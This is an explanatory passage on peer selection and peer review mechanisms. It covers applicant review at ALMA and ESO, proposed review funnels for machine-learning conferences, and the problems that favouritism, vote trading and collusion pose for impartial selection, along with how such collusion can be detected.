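Carpenter and Corvillón compared five years of applicant review at ALMA with eight years of panels. The applicants agreed with one another about as often as panel members did before meeting. Discussion raised agreement within the panels to between 63 and 71 percent. Most patterns in the rankings, such as which regions' proposals did well, stayed the same. ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it switched to applicant review, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also can't rule out sabotage, because a dishonest low rank looks the same as an honest disagreement.

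ESO uses applicant review for shorter requests. *Distributed Peer Review at ESO* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Period 115 round, applicants reviewed 344 proposals and panels reviewed 416. Those 344 accounted for about half of the proposals but only 20 percent of the observing time. Each proposal goes to ten reviewers, who grade it from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (unsuitable).

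The Gemini Observatory tested the method in 2014 on Canadian-led proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (Mason, Côté and colleagues, 2014) reports some correlation between the applicants' grades and the official committee's, although the applicants with the committee's favourite proposals had not taken part. One person declined to take part because they expected to get telescope time anyway. Gemini went on to use applicant review for its Fast Turnaround programme, which is limited to 10 percent of the telescope time, according to Kerzendorf and colleagues. Outside astronomy, the Volkswagen Foundation has run a trial with grant applicants, and *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* (Stafford, Butters and colleagues) compares it with a traditional panel.

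The procedures at ALMA and ESO are not impartial, because reviewers compete with the proposals they judge. At ALMA, a reviewer who moves a rival from first to last in her ranking worsens the rival's average place by 0.9. The rival can then fall many positions, because the averages are close together. The reviewer gains much less. If ALMA simply averaged the ranks, she could overtake at most the ten proposals she had read, out of about 1,600, and that would help her only if she was just below the cut-off.

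The method ALMA described for 2021 in its *Frequently Asked Questions* also adjusted for the strength of the other proposals in each set. This is fairer to a good proposal in a strong set, but it gives a reviewer another way to help herself. If she gives a high rank to a proposal that beat hers in someone else's set, the adjustment counts that loss less against her, though she would have to guess which proposals had beaten hers.

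ESO's grades allow a different kind of manipulation. ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* guidelines state that proposals with grades above 3.0 are not eligible for telescope time. In a plain average of ten grades, one reviewer who gives a 5 instead of a 2 raises the result by 0.3, enough to move a rival's proposal from 2.8 to 3.1 and make it ineligible.

Both observatories take a proposal off a reviewer's list if the reviewer declares that it competes directly with their own. This helps honest reviewers avoid a conflict of interest, but one who wants to harm a rival can keep the rival's proposal by not declaring it.

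An observatory could remove the incentive with little loss in the total score of the proposals it approves. If it approved 230 proposals and each person reviewed ten, the selection probabilities of Credible Subset would guarantee 96 percent of the usual total. Applicants with several proposals would need a larger margin, since ALMA (2025) lets one person review up to three sets of ten. Some excellent proposals would be rejected at random, which applicants would resent, but chance already plays a large part in the results because reviewers agree only 56 percent of the time.

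### Review under a flood of papers

Machine-learning conferences now face the same shortage of reviewers on a much larger scale. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, and estimates that the 2026 reviews took 184,000 hours. Some conferences have responded by limiting how many papers an author may submit, but in the paper's simulations these limits save little work and don't improve the selection.

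They propose that each submission bring its own reviewer, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. For every 1,000 submissions, the process would work like this:

1. An AI system checks the papers for clarity and basic errors, and turns back 200.
2. Authors rank short summaries of the remaining 800 in sets of ten. Twenty authors rank each summary.
3. The best 300 papers each get three full reviews, and the conference accepts 245.

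In the simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of six. A paper that belongs between the top 3 and top 10 percent has a 95.5 percent chance of acceptance, compared with 74 percent today. The simulation models each judgement as the paper's true quality plus random error, so it leaves out authors who deliberately rank strong rivals last. With 20 rankings per summary, one such author can worsen a rival's average place by at most 0.45, half as much as at ALMA, but that could still keep a paper near the cut-off out of the final 300.

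Impartiality requires much less random rejection when a conference accepts many papers. A conference that accepts 7,500 papers and asks each author for three reviews could use the probabilities of Credible Subset and reject each credible paper by lot only 0.04 percent of the time. That calculation assumes one paper per author. An author with 20 papers, the most that ICLR will allow for 2027, can help any of them by marking down a rival, so the conference would also have to treat as credible all the papers that her reviews could get accepted.

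## Friends, coalitions and careless voters

An impartial rule stops a member from using her vote to help herself. She can still use it to help a friend, trade it for a colleague's vote, or cast it without thinking. The theory assumes that a member with nothing to gain will give her honest opinion, and each of these behaviors breaks that assumption.

### Voting for a friend

Suppose the six colleagues draw one ballot at random and give the prize to the person it names. If Ana names her friend Dan instead of Ben, whom she named in the original vote, her own chance stays at one in three, but Dan's rises from zero to one in six and Ben's falls from a half to a third. She would also have reason to switch if Dan meant nothing to her and Ben were an enemy.

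Any rule that lets a member's vote affect which of the others wins has this weakness, because the member can use that vote to help a friend.

Alon and colleagues partly address this. In their model, a member gains 1 if she is selected and another β for each selected person she honestly approves of. Their random-group lotteries remain strategyproof because more votes raise a candidate's chance of selection. But this assumes that a member wants the people she approves of to win. If Ana thinks Ben deserves the prize but wants Dan to win because she likes him, she gains by naming Dan under the same lottery.

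Favouritism is common in practice. Olckers and Walsh describe a study in which employees marked down coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to overrate those who were not. The Indian business owners who ranked one another placed friends and relatives too high, especially when grants were at stake. Even so, a biased peer vote may be better than an outside committee, which can cost more and make worse choices.

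### Asking people who are neutral

Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study an organiser who wants to give a grant to somebody needy. The members all know who is needy, but the organiser does not. Any two members are friends, enemies or neutral toward each other. Each member cares first about her own chance of winning. If that stays the same, she wants to make

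$$w_f\sum_{j\in F_i}p_j-w_e\sum_{j\in E_i}p_j$$

as large as possible, where $p_j$ is member $j$'s chance, $F_i$ and $E_i$ are her friends and enemies, and $w_f$ and $w_e$ are positive weights. She prefers a friend to win even if the friend isn't needy. A rule that makes honesty safe must therefore be impartial and also stop her from improving this second quantity.

If the organiser knows who is neutral toward whom, she can use only reports from neutral people. A member is eligible if everyone neutral toward her reports that she is needy. An eligible member's chance of being chosen is one divided by the number of people who seem needy, which the organiser works out without using reports from that member, her friends or her enemies.

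Suppose the six colleagues form three pairs of friends (Ana and Ben, Cleo and Dan, Eve and Finn) and are neutral towards everyone else. Only Ana and Cleo are needy. If all six are honest, Ana and Cleo each have a 1/2 chance. Ben might try to help Ana by reporting that Cleo isn't needy. Cleo's chance then falls to zero, but Ana's stays at 1/2, because the organiser ignores Ben when calculating it. Ben's lie therefore creates a 1/2 chance that nobody gets the grant.

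This rule always finds a needy member if there is one, everyone is honest, and every two members have somebody neutral toward both. A similar rule can get honest reports from enemies. If Ana dislikes Ben, Cleo and Dan equally, she doesn't care which of them wins. The organiser can use her reports on Ben and Cleo if any chance of winning they lose goes to Dan. For this to work throughout the group, one member must receive the chances the others lose, and every two of the others must share an enemy who is also that member's enemy. The same method works with friends in place of enemies.

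### When the organiser doesn't know the relationships

Bloch and colleagues prove that with four or more members, no rule can always reward honesty and always find a needy member unless the organiser knows something about the relationships. Two situations are enough to show this for a group of four:

- **Situation 1.** Only Ana is needy. Ana and Ben are enemies, and all other pairs are neutral.
- **Situation 2.** Only Dan is needy. Cleo and Dan are enemies, and all other pairs are neutral.

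When everyone reports honestly in situation 1, Ana wins for certain. If she switches to the report she would give in situation 2, she still wins, because her report can't affect her own chance. If Ben then also switches to his situation 2 report, Ana must still win. Otherwise Ben could hurt Ana, his enemy, by lying.

If everyone instead reports honestly in situation 2, Dan wins. Suppose Dan then switches to his report from situation 1, and his enemy Cleo switches to hers. Dan still wins, by the same reasoning. But both sequences of switches end with the same reports, in which Ana and Ben describe situation 2 while Cleo and Dan describe situation 1. This is a contradiction, because Ana and Dan can't both win the single grant.

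Bloch and colleagues then compare two rules that give members no reason to lie but sometimes fail to give the grant to someone needy. Under the first, a member drawn at random gives the grant to a friend, if she has any. She likes her friends equally, so she may as well choose a needy one. Under the second, two members are drawn and everyone else votes between them. Voters who favour one of the two choose that person, and the rest vote for whoever is needy.

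If each of the six colleagues is needy with probability 1/2, the chances of finding a needy winner are as follows:

| Rule | Three pairs of friends | All six are friends |
|---|---|---|
| Name from a hat | 50% | 50% |
| One member chooses | 50% | 97% |
| Vote between two | 75% | 75% |

If each member has only one friend, the member who chooses has no real choice. In the vote between two finalists, their friends' votes cancel out, and the remaining two colleagues decide the result by voting honestly.

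Bloch and colleagues also consider groups in which friends of friends are friends, enemies of enemies are friends and friends of enemies are enemies. If such a group consists of two hostile camps, even an organiser who knows all the relationships can't always find a needy member. The same is true of two circles of friends who are neutral toward each other, because everyone favours their own circle. A third, unconnected circle solves the problem because its members are neutral between the other two.

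### Speaking in turn

Economists who study biased juries have found mechanisms that do better by weakening the requirement for honesty. These mechanisms need only lead members to be honest when they speak in turn and correctly predict how the rest will respond. Honesty doesn't have to be the best choice whatever others do. *A natural mechanism for eliciting rankings when jurors have favorites* (Adachi, 2014) uses this approach to obtain the correct ranking from jurors who have friends among the contestants.

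*Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (Amorós, 2025) shows that Adachi's mechanism and an earlier one by Amorós can fail if jurors also have enemies. In the model, all the members know who deserves to win, but no outsider can check. Each member most wants to win herself and may have one enemy, known to the organiser, whom she ranks last. Among the others, she prefers the deserving winner.

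In the new mechanism, the first member names somebody:

- If she names herself, the turn passes to the next member.
- If she names her enemy, the enemy wins.
- If she names anyone else and has no enemy, that person wins.
- If she names anyone else and has an enemy, a member who is impartial between that person and the enemy chooses which of the two wins.

If everyone before the last member names herself, the last member's choice wins, even if it is the last member.

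Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan speak in that order. Dan deserves to win, and only Ana has an enemy, who is Dan. She can't stop him from winning. If she names Cleo, Ben chooses between Cleo and Dan, and picks Dan. If she names herself, the turn passes to Ben, who can name Dan or pass the turn to Cleo. Cleo can then name Dan or pass the turn to him.

The order of speakers has to meet some conditions, and for every two candidates there must be a third member who is an enemy of neither. Amorós proves that no mechanism works without such members. If every other member is an enemy of at least one of the two, the members' preferences may be the same whichever candidate deserves to win, so their behaviour can't show which one does.

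These mechanisms, too, rely on everyone agreeing about who deserves to win.

### Trading votes

Members who care only about themselves can still gain by cooperating. In the original vote, Dan names Ana, Eve names Ben, and nobody names Dan or Eve. The two-group lottery makes each member a voter or a candidate by coin toss and settles ties by lot. Under this lottery, Dan and Eve each have about a 4 percent chance of winning, mostly from draws in which no candidate has a counted vote.

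If Dan and Eve agree to name each other, each has a 15 percent chance of winning. Neither could have gained by changing only their own vote, because Dan's chance depends on Eve's vote and hers on his. Impartiality also makes the deal easier to keep, because Dan loses nothing by honouring his promise, whereas under the most-votes rule he might do better by breaking it.

The group could toss the coins before the vote, so that a member who becomes a voter knows nobody can repay her with votes. But Dan and Eve could agree before the toss that if only one of them becomes a voter, that person will name the other.

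Alon and colleagues prove that preventing such deals removes almost all the benefit of using lotteries. They call a rule group-strategyproof if no set of members can all improve their chances by misreporting together. When members may abstain, no such rule for one prize can guarantee more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the highest score. Picking a member at random already guarantees 1/*n*, so in a group of 100 the guarantee can rise only from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent.

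The proof needs a coalition of only two members. Suppose all the ballots are blank. At least two members, say Ana and Ben, each have a chance of at most 1/(*n* − 1) of being chosen, because otherwise the chances would add up to more than 1. If they vote for each other, they must not both gain, so at least one of them, say Ana, still has a chance of at most 1/(*n* − 1). If Ana then withdraws her vote for Ben, her chance stays the same, even though she is now the only member with any votes.

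A group can at least avoid rules that invite collusion. Olckers and Walsh give the example of a charity that helps anyone whose neighbour confirms that she is poor. A rich applicant could offer the neighbour part of the money. Under a scheme by the economist Ashok Rai, two neighbours who both claim to be poor get half the budget each, but if they agree that only one is poor, that person gets all of it. A poor person therefore loses money by backing a rich neighbour's false claim. The drawback is that a poor person with a poor neighbour gets less than one with a rich neighbour.

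### Two reviewers are enough

In *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) simulated collusion under the NSF pilot's rules, with 25 applicants and funding for the top 15 percent. The bonus for a perfect match with the overall ranking was worth about two places.

The bonus deterred one kind of cheating by a lone applicant. Without the bonus, the applicant with the fifth-best proposal could raise her chance of funding by up to 30 percentage points by reversing her ranking, but with it, the same lie lowered her chance by about eight points. Naghizadeh and Liu tested only this lie, so others might still have worked.

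It did not deter pairs of applicants from colluding. In one case, the applicant with the eighth-best proposal reviewed the sixth-best, put it first and reversed the order of the rest. This lowered his own chance of funding, which was already small, by about 0.3 percentage points and raised his ally's by almost 30. An applicant could even arrange for someone to submit a weak proposal just to gain a friendly reviewer. Two applicants with fairly strong proposals could also both gain by agreeing to put each other first and rank the others honestly.

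Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that organisers collect conflicts of interest before showing applicants the list of names, and never let two applicants review each other. The second measure prevents two applicants from trading favours directly, but not a ring in which Ana favours Ben, Ben favours Cleo and Cleo favours Ana.

### Looking for the conspirators

If organisers can't prevent collusion, they can look for signs of it afterwards. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, remove all the reviews by a suspected group and see what changes. They use three tests:

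1. Do fewer of the group's own papers get accepted?
2. Do the average scores of other people's papers rise?
3. In the original reviews, do scores for the group's papers vary unusually widely, as they might if friends and honest reviewers disagreed?

They repeat each calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flag the suspects only if fewer than about 1 percent of these groups give a result at least as extreme.

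Nobody has a reliable list of real conspirators, so Rabinovitz and colleagues planted artificial ones in two sets of reviews. The larger set had 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, and the smaller came from a trial with 136 reviewers. The ICLR reviewers were anonymous, so the researchers assigned reviewers at random. Members of a ring were 2.5 times as likely as chance to review one another's papers. Together, the tests reliably caught most kinds of ring when the ring had about 20 members at the conference or 25 in the trial. Each test raised false alarms less than 1 percent of the time.

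Organisers usually don't have a suspected group to test. Rabinovitz and colleagues therefore sort reviewers by research interests and institution, pick the most suspicious clusters, and add or remove people one at a time. Each test produces its own list of suspects, which organisers can combine in different ways:

| Whom to suspect | Share of the ring caught | Share of suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
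| Anyone on at least one list | About 80% | About 55% |
| Anyone on at least two lists | About 20% | Over 90% for larger rings |

The longer list is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but almost half the people on it are innocent. The shorter list consistently passed a stricter statistical check only when the ring had about 120 members. Neither list helps much against the pairs that Naghizadeh and Liu studied. The tests compare suspects with random groups, so specialists who honestly admire one another's work might also look suspicious.

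A lone manipulator is hard to spot too, but people are not always good at cheating. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which researchers encouraged students to manipulate rankings. Many reversed their true rankings, which did not help them and could promote their closest rivals. With hints and a few practice rounds, most learned to put close rivals last and distant ones first.

### Why read the proposals?

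A member with no friends, enemies or allies in the group may still vote carelessly. Suppose 100 researchers choose a prizewinner by drawing one of their ballots at random, and a careful choice takes ten hours of reading. A researcher's ballot has a 1 percent chance of counting and no effect on her own prospects, so even if she wants the best colleague to win, she may name the first person who comes to mind.

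The organiser can require every applicant to return a ballot, but that doesn't ensure they fill it in carefully. If some answers can be checked, she can test for care directly. For example, an instructor whose students mark one another can grade a few assignments herself and include them in every student's pile. Students don't know which ones she has graded, so they have to take care with all of them.

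Opinions about who deserves a prize can't be checked against a correct answer, and a bonus for agreeing with others encourages members to guess the popular view. Peer prediction, a family of payment schemes for reports that can't be checked, tries to avoid this by also asking members to predict what others will say.

In a scheme by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes, the organiser might ask everyone whether Ben deserves a grant. Eve predicts a 40 percent chance that Finn will say yes. The organiser raises Eve's forecast to, say, 50 percent if Ana says yes, and lowers it to 30 percent if she says no. He then pays Ana according to how well the adjusted forecast predicts Finn's answer.

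Suppose Ana thinks Ben does deserve it. Her own opinion is some evidence that others will agree, so she puts the chance that Finn says yes at 45 percent, a little higher than Eve did. That is closer to 50 than to 30, so she should say yes. A simple payment for matching Finn would have encouraged her to say no, because she still thinks he will probably say no.

This works only if Eve and Finn are honest and Ana's opinion helps her predict theirs. The three could also agree on their answers in advance, so the scheme doesn't prevent collusion. But it can work outside the laboratory. Olckers and Walsh report that the researchers who studied business owners in India adapted this scheme and found that paying for accuracy reduced favouritism toward friends and family.

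### Keeping the reward separate from the prize

A bonus that raises a reviewer's place in the ranking, like the pilot's, cannot be impartial, because it makes her ballot affect her own chance of selection. Naghizadeh and Liu still see an advantage in this kind of reward, since the organiser knows that every applicant wants funding but can't be sure how much they value anything else. They also found that the bonus made a strong applicant who reviewed poorly less likely to win. Even when everyone reviewed perfectly, it shifted some applicants' chances of funding by about four percentage points, because some reviewers happened to get sets of proposals that were harder to match with the overall ranking. Reviewers of controversial proposals also tended to lose out, since they were more likely to disagree.

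A separate reward for honesty, such as money or fewer reviews next year, doesn't affect a member's chance of selection. It can also be much smaller under an impartial rule than under the most-votes rule, where it has to outweigh the prize Ana could win by lying. An impartial rule removes that gain, so the reward only has to make up for the hours of reading and any wish to help a friend.

The organiser still has to choose the reward carefully. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest limiting poor reviewers' future submissions, but a member's reviews would then affect her chance of winning in the next round.
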